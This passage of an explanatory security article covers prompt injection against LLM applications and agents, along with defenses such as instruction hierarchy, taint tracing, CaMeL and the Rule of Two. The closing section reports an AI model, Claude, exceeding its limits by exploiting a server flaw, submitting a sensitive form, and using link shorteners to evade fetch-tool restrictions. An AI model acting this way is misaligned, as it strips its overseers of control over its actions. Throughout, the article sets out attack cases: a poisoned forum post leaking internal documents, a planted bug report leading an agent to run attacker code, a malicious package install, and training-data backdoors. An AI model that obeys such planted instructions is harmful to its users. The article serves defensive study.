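Harang and his co-authors make an exception for deliberately poisoned training data. An attacker who gets malicious samples into the training set can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. The result is a particular file of weights, the numbers that training produces, which users can identify and stop using. A CVE might help them do so, although Harang and his co-authors think supply-chain checks are often better, even in this case. Treating the model's output as untrusted gives an application some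 protection against undiscovered backdoors.

### Guardrails and training as layers

None of this means rejecting guardrails or training. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published under Harang's name in September 2025, divides an attack into five stages. The attacker studies the system (recon), places hostile text where the model will read it (poison), takes control of the output (hijack), makes that control last (persist) and does damage (impact). In systems that act on their own, the attacker can also repeat the process and spread to other data or users.

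The post recommends making each stage of an attack harder. To counter recon, developers should keep details of their guardrails out of the application's replies, which would have helped in the cassiterite case. To counter poisoning, they should apply guardrails to users' text, retrieved documents and data from tools, and perhaps rephrase incoming text to disrupt planted instructions. To counter hijacking, they should use adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, along with instruction-hierarchy techniques and guardrails on the output. They should also require approval for sensitive actions and give tools as little privilege as possible.

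In NVIDIA's worked example, an attacker hides instructions in a forum post, and a company's RAG application copies the post into the same database as internal documents. When an employee asks about a related topic, the instructions make the model leak the internal documents through a web address, as in the picture attack described earlier. NVIDIA says that an injection detector on incoming posts can "help complicate" the attack, but the detector has to recognize the injection. Processing the forum text and the internal documents in separate calls to the model does more, because even if the attack goes undetected, the hijacked call has no internal documents to leak.

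Lynch and Harang take the same approach in their 2025 slides. They tell developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, but still to put guardrails on inputs and outputs.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website for known attacks. A firewall is useful in front of an insecure application that nobody can properly repair, but it doesn't make the application secure.

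In August 2026, NVIDIA's AI safety and security teams made a sharper distinction between behavioral and infrastructure controls. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives the company's position, which is not necessarily Harang's. Behavioral controls, such as prompts, model safeguards and the logic of the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools), influence what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls, such as isolation, identity checks and access policies, determine what it can do. NVIDIA considers both necessary but only the infrastructure "authoritative".

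Under one of NVIDIA's rules, a risk signal, such as a suspicious score from a guardrail classifier, may reduce an agent's permissions but never increase them. An attacker who fools the classifier then gains only the permissions the agent already had. If a low score could unlock extra access, an attacker could get that access just by fooling the classifier.

NVIDIA promotes both its own guardrail software and its own secure runtime, OpenShell, so it has a commercial interest in both kinds of control. Infrastructure controls also fail, as the sandbox escapes in the previous section show, and NVIDIA concedes that an access policy can be wrong. But engineers can usually trace an escape to a particular flaw and close that route for every input. When a model follows a planted instruction, by contrast, its developer can train it on that example and still not know which other wordings would work.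 *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likens safety fine-tuning to the cat-and-mouse game of traditional cybersecurity, in which defenders patch one attack and leave many similar ones open.

### Training against prompt injection

The best case for relying more on the model is that developers can now train it specifically to resist injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a web page or a tool's results. If a web page tells the model to do something the user didn't ask for, the model should ignore that instruction.

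SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the data that accompanies a task. Training uses pairs of replies, one that does the task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and makes the model prefer the first. This is closer to Harang's problem than ordinary refusal training is, because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model has to learn whose instructions to follow rather than which topics to avoid.

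Models have become much more resistant to attack. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5 in June 2026, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

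Attack success depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that show no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was lower but still 57.1%.

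*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the main evidence that published failure rates can mislead. The researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, special prompts and further training. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

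The study predates the 2026 models, so its 90% figure isn't an estimate of how often they fail. Anthropic's coding test also used adaptive attacks, which makes its low figure more impressive than a near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks. But the next attacker may adapt in ways the testers didn't. NVIDIA points out that a poor benchmark score shows that a model has weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that it is secure, because the developer may have trained it on the published attacks.

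Training may also have limits. In July 2026, Slashdot carried a report on researchers who found that attackers could write text that imitates a more trusted role, such as the user's. An instruction hierarchy depends on the model correctly identifying the source of each instruction, and the researchers think no amount of training will fully solve this problem.

Further training can also undo a model's safety behavior, and Microsoft reported in February 2026 that very little was needed to do so in 15 models. An outsider who can only send text to a model can't use this result directly, because it requires retraining the model. But many companies adapt models to their own needs, and Microsoft advises them to repeat their safety tests when they do. It also says that alignment meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments.

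### When a low failure rate is enough

Willison wrote in September 2025 that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the 1% that works. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
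| 1% | 9.6% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

A defense that stops 99% of attacks will probably fail against someone who tries 200 times. Lowering the attack success rate to 0.01% helps a great deal, unless the attacker can automate the attempts and nobody limits how many they make.

Real attempts aren't independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would have been practically certain to succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Some test scenarios must have resisted nearly every attempt, while others failed quickly. The formula can therefore overstate the danger to one well-defended target. But an attacker with many targets doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. Someone who emails 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.1% chance of obeying can expect about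 ten to obey.

Whether ten is too many depends on what the assistants can do. A company might accept ten misleading summaries. Lynch and Harang accept the risk of misinformation, with citations and user education to reduce it, and attribute most of the remaining risk to tools. If each assistant can pay a $50,000 invoice, the same email campaign costs the victims $500,000. A $100 spending limit on each assistant would reduce the loss to $1,000 without making the model any harder to fool.

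A low failure rate is enough when each failure does little harm, when people can reverse the damage, or when the application can cut off an attacker after a few attempts.

However, security boundaries can't entirely replace good model behavior. As with the email tool, a request can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted. When an attack uses only the permissions a task needs, the only automatic protection may be a model that recognizes the planted instruction and ignores it. The more a user wants an assistant to do without asking, the more security depends on how often the model fails to ignore such instructions.

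## Applying the principle to agents that choose their own actions

An agent that follows planted text can do more damage than a chatbot, because it acts on its output and uses the result to decide what to do next. In their 2025 Black Hat talk, Lynch and Harang reduced attacks on agents to a three-step pattern they called the "Universal Antipattern". Untrusted input enters a system. A component that an attacker can manipulate, such as an LLM, processes it. The result reaches a tool, which acts on it.

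In one demonstration, the attacker's input was a bug report on an open-source project where anyone could post one. A developer asked an agent to help resolve the project's open reports. The agent read the attacker's report, treated its text as instructions, and ran a program that gave the attacker control of the machine.

In another version, the attacker proposed a change to the project that added a new package. The developer asked the agent to test proposed changes, so the agent installed the package, and the installation ran the attacker's code. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still have installed the package, because doing so was part of the testing the developer had asked for.

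Lynch and Harang derive their defenses from three principles. The first is to assume prompt injection, just as security teams often assume that someone has already broken in.

The second is "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". This applies to both the data in the prompt and the tools, so they advise developers to process untrusted and sensitive data separately. They also warn that an application probably has more tools than its developers think. Displaying a reply, writing a log or saving a note for the next session can have effects that an attacker wants.

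The third is "Once tainted, always untrusted". Taint is a mark on data, or on a run of a program, showing that untrusted input has influenced it. A model's summary of a hostile web page is still tainted, because it may repeat an instruction planted in the page. Willison quotes Schneier and Barath Raghavan on the dilemma this creates for an agent with a long history. The agent can either clear the history and lose its context, or keep the history along with the contamination.

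Checking untrusted data limits what an attacker can do with it but doesn't make it trustworthy, so the third principle still applies. For example, if ordinary code extracts a price from a web page and checks that it is a number below 1,000, the number can't carry an instruction, but it may still be the wrong price.

### Four levels of autonomy

NVIDIA's February 2025 post *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts applications by how much control the model has over the order of events. Lynch and Harang use these levels in their slides. NVIDIA's author page for Martin Sablotny, a red-team colleague of Harang's, lists the post.

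| Level | Name | How the application chooses its steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inference API | One request leads to one call to one model. |
| 1 | Deterministic system | Several calls follow in a fixed order, whatever the user or the model writes. |
| 2 | Weakly autonomous system | At fixed points, the model decides whether and how to call a tool or another model. The path never loops back. |
| 3 | Fully autonomous system | The model decides what to call and when, revises its plan, and decides when to stop. |

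A Level 2 application with three decision points and two options at each has at most eight paths, so a developer can inspect them all. A Level 3 agent that can call any of five tools at each step has about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten calls.

NVIDIA says that more autonomy makes an agent's behavior harder to predict, and therefore where untrusted data might end up, but doesn't in itself mean more risk. The risk comes mostly from the agent's tools, especially those that need the user's authority or change something physical, such as tools that make purchases, send emails or move a robot. If an agent has no such tool, the main danger is misinformation, however complicated its workflow.

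By this account, a Level 3 agent that can only search a public encyclopedia is safer than a Level 1 application that reads incoming invoices and pays them. However, according to *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* (Witts, 2025), a report on the Black Hat talk, Harang's framework ranks Level 3 agents as the highest risk. The two statements are compatible if Level 3 agents usually have powerful tools, as coding agents do.

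But autonomy and tools are harder to separate than the framework suggests, because an agent can combine tools. NVIDIA's red team reported in July 2026 that tools for reading and writing files often gave agents unexpected ways to run code, even without a command line. A developer who rates each tool separately might consider both harmless. An agent with more freedom to choose its next step can try more such combinations.

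An agent can also repair a failed attack. One of Lynch and Harang's slides shows an agent trying to install a malicious test package from Harang's own GitHub account. The installation failed because the address was misspelled, so the agent worked out the correct spelling and tried again.

### Tracing taint through a sequence and a loop

Taint tracing means marking a run once it has received untrusted data, then either blocking sensitive tools or asking the user to authorize them again. In a fixed sequence, a developer can do most of this on paper. Suppose an application does the following every morning:

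1. It fetches a competitor's web page.
2. It reads the company's sales figures.
3. A model compares the two.
4. A model writes a sales report.
5. The application emails the report to the sales team.

If the model in step 4 receives the comparison, the web page taints steps 3, 4 and 5. Whoever controls the page may be able to influence an email that the company sends to its own staff. The developer can fix this by having the application read the figures, write the report and email it before fetching the page. Then only the comparison is tainted, and the application can show it on screen as plain text, without links or pictures that might leak the figures.

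Suppose the company gives a Level 3 agent the same job of keeping the sales team informed about competitors. In its second step, the agent fetches the web page, and the text stays in its prompt. The model chooses the third step after reading everything so far, including the page. If it queries the sales database, the figures may be accurate, but the page could have influenced which figures it retrieved. The fourth step depends on the page, the query and the result. Nothing in the loop removes the taint, so it carries over to every later step.

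The agent may also save notes for its next session. If it saves them without the mark for untrusted input, that session will wrongly appear free of such input.

NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" for Level 3 systems in general, yet recommends it for those systems. The difficulty is mainly in showing that a particular later step is still clean, or knowing in advance which steps will be. It's easy to mark the whole run as tainted as soon as anything untrusted enters.

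The recommended controls become more restrictive with each level. At Level 0, ordinary security for web services is enough. At Level 1, developers should trace the data by hand and put the steps in a safe order. At Level 2, they should list the paths, find those that carry untrusted data to a sensitive tool, and isolate or sanitize that data. If they can't do this reliably, a person should approve the action.

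Level 3 calls for taint tracing and mandatory sanitizing of untrusted data when the agent retrieves it. If neither is possible, the last resort is to require approval for every use of a sensitive tool. In his talk, Harang also suggests the simpler step of using less autonomy wherever the task allows, as with the morning sales report, which doesn't need a loop.

### Human approval as the fallback

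Companies rely heavily on human approval. The 2026 reference design in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* still requires a person to approve any action that changes a system's state.

NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance on coding agents is more wary of relying on human approval. It warns of habituation, in which developers who receive constant requests start approving them without reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The developer will see a hostile request about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

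The guidance says products must never remember earlier answers to approval requests, even though doing so would reduce the number of requests. A developer might have a good reason to let the agent edit a file that runs whenever a terminal opens. If the product remembers that approval, an attacker who later controls the agent can add hostile code to the same file without triggering a new request.

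On its own, this rule would make habituation worse, so NVIDIA recommends asking the developer about fewer kinds of action. The agent can work freely on most files in its workspace, while company policy blocks the most dangerous actions even if the developer would approve them. Specific operations the agent needs can go on a list of permitted ones. The developer then decides only the remaining cases, which should be infrequent and unforeseen. This approach requires a sandbox strict enough for the agent to work inside it unsupervised.

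Even a developer who reads every request may not have enough information to judge it. A request to install a package looks routine and doesn't show what the package will do. In one of Lynch and Harang's demonstrations, a settings file for the coding tool Cursor contained invisible instructions for the agent to find an excuse for the user to run the attacker's command. An attacker can therefore influence the agent's explanation as well as its action. It is safer for ordinary code, rather than the agent, to show the exact recipient, amount or command, but the user still has to understand it, and far fewer people can judge a long shell command than an $80 payment to a supplier they know.

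Witts notes that Cursor also had an auto-run feature, which executed commands without asking. Users have a reason to turn on such features because an agent that keeps stopping for permission saves them less time.

### Can a tainted agent still be useful?

Strict tainting has the same drawback as NVIDIA's strictest rule on permissions, which left an email assistant unable to answer a stranger's message. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber and book a visit. Once the agent has read strangers' web pages, it can't email the plumber, add the visit to the user's calendar or pay a deposit without approval. Making the user approve every step brings back the problem of users approving requests out of habit.

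#### CaMeL

One approach is to track taint more precisely. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. Suppose the user writes, "Forward the latest invoice from our printer to Anna." The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the invoice, looks up Anna's address and forwards the invoice to her. If a step requires reading the invoice, a second model with no tools reads it and can only return a value, such as a date.

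An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Before it calls a tool, it checks the values against a policy, which might require a recipient's address to come from the user or the address book. An instruction planted in the invoice can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the invoice, but it can still produce a false date. CaMeL thus applies the third principle to individual values rather than to the whole run.

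The best independent evidence comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten defenses with five models. Its attack software used a separate LLM to rewrite each planted instruction over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack present.

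The loss may not be inherent in tracking where data came from. ROPE, another defense that does so, lost at most 7 percentage points. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. The main tests used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger planning model might complete more tasks under CaMeL's restrictions.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are more dangerous. They distinguished requests that specify everything, requests that leave details to outside text ("pay the bill in this file"), and requests that leave the action to outside text ("do everything on the to-do list at this address"). With no defense, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types.

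CaMeL's method also has trouble with open-ended requests. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount and payee come from an untrusted file, so the policy must block the payment, require the user's approval or allow it despite the risk. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, the planning model can't write the program without reading the list. The objection to strict tainting is therefore strongest for such requests, where better tracking doesn't answer it.

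#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser rule that needs no special interpreter. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes the state of something or communicates with the outside.

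An agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval, if it needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally in the same session. In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, withhold the private mail, restrict sending to trusted recipients, or have the user check each draft.

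An agent can sometimes change its combination of capabilities partway through. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. It can't switch back, because the web text remains in the prompt.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply at the design stage, and it follows from Lynch and Harang's advice to separate untrusted from sensitive data. But Meta supports it with hypothetical examples and no measurements, so nobody can compare its drawbacks with CaMeL's. It also often relies on human approval. In Meta's travel assistant example, the agent reads the web and holds private information, so the user has to confirm every booking. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm blindly and that approval works poorly for background tasks.

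The plumber task needs all three properties if the agent uses the user's calendar and address. Under either scheme, the user would probably have to choose the plumber or approve the booking. That is little work for one booking, but it becomes a burden if the agent makes 50 such decisions a day.

### Agents that exceed their limits without an attacker

Under Harang's definition, an attacker must be a person who can get content into the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that don't fit this definition. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.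 Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's response.

Anthropic describes these as unintended actions by the model, not as attacks through planted text. Taint tracing would offer little protection against them. If an agent has read only its developer's instructions and trusted files, its run isn't marked as tainted, and the agent can still use all its tools.

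Harang comes closest to this case in the 2025 talk, where, in Witts's paraphrase, he said that designing for prompt injection also guards against hallucinations that cause unintended actions without any malicious input. But a hallucination is a mistake, whereas an agent that looks for a way around a restriction is behaving more like an attacker. Applying the principle to such agents goes beyond Harang's own texts.

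NVIDIA extended the principle in its August 2026 post on behavioral and infrastructure controls. After citing recent cases of agents exceeding their intended limits, NVIDIA said developers should treat the model and everything else above the security boundary as untrusted, because any of it may be "mistaken, compromised, or adversarial". The agents in those cases were running with reduced model safeguards, so they may not be typical of ordinary products.

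Extending the principle to these agents is reasonable for controls that work regardless of why the agent acts. If a fetch tool checks only the address it receives, a shortened link can hide the destination. A network filter that checks every connection, including redirects, can still block the connection, whether the link came from an attacker or the model chose it without outside influence. The filter also protects the owners of other websites, whom Harang's advice mostly leaves out because it focuses on the application and its users.

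Form submissions are harder to control because many web agents have to make them, and a network filter that allows the site can't distinguish proper submissions from improper ones. The developer would have to block form submissions on that site or have someone read each form before the agent sends it.
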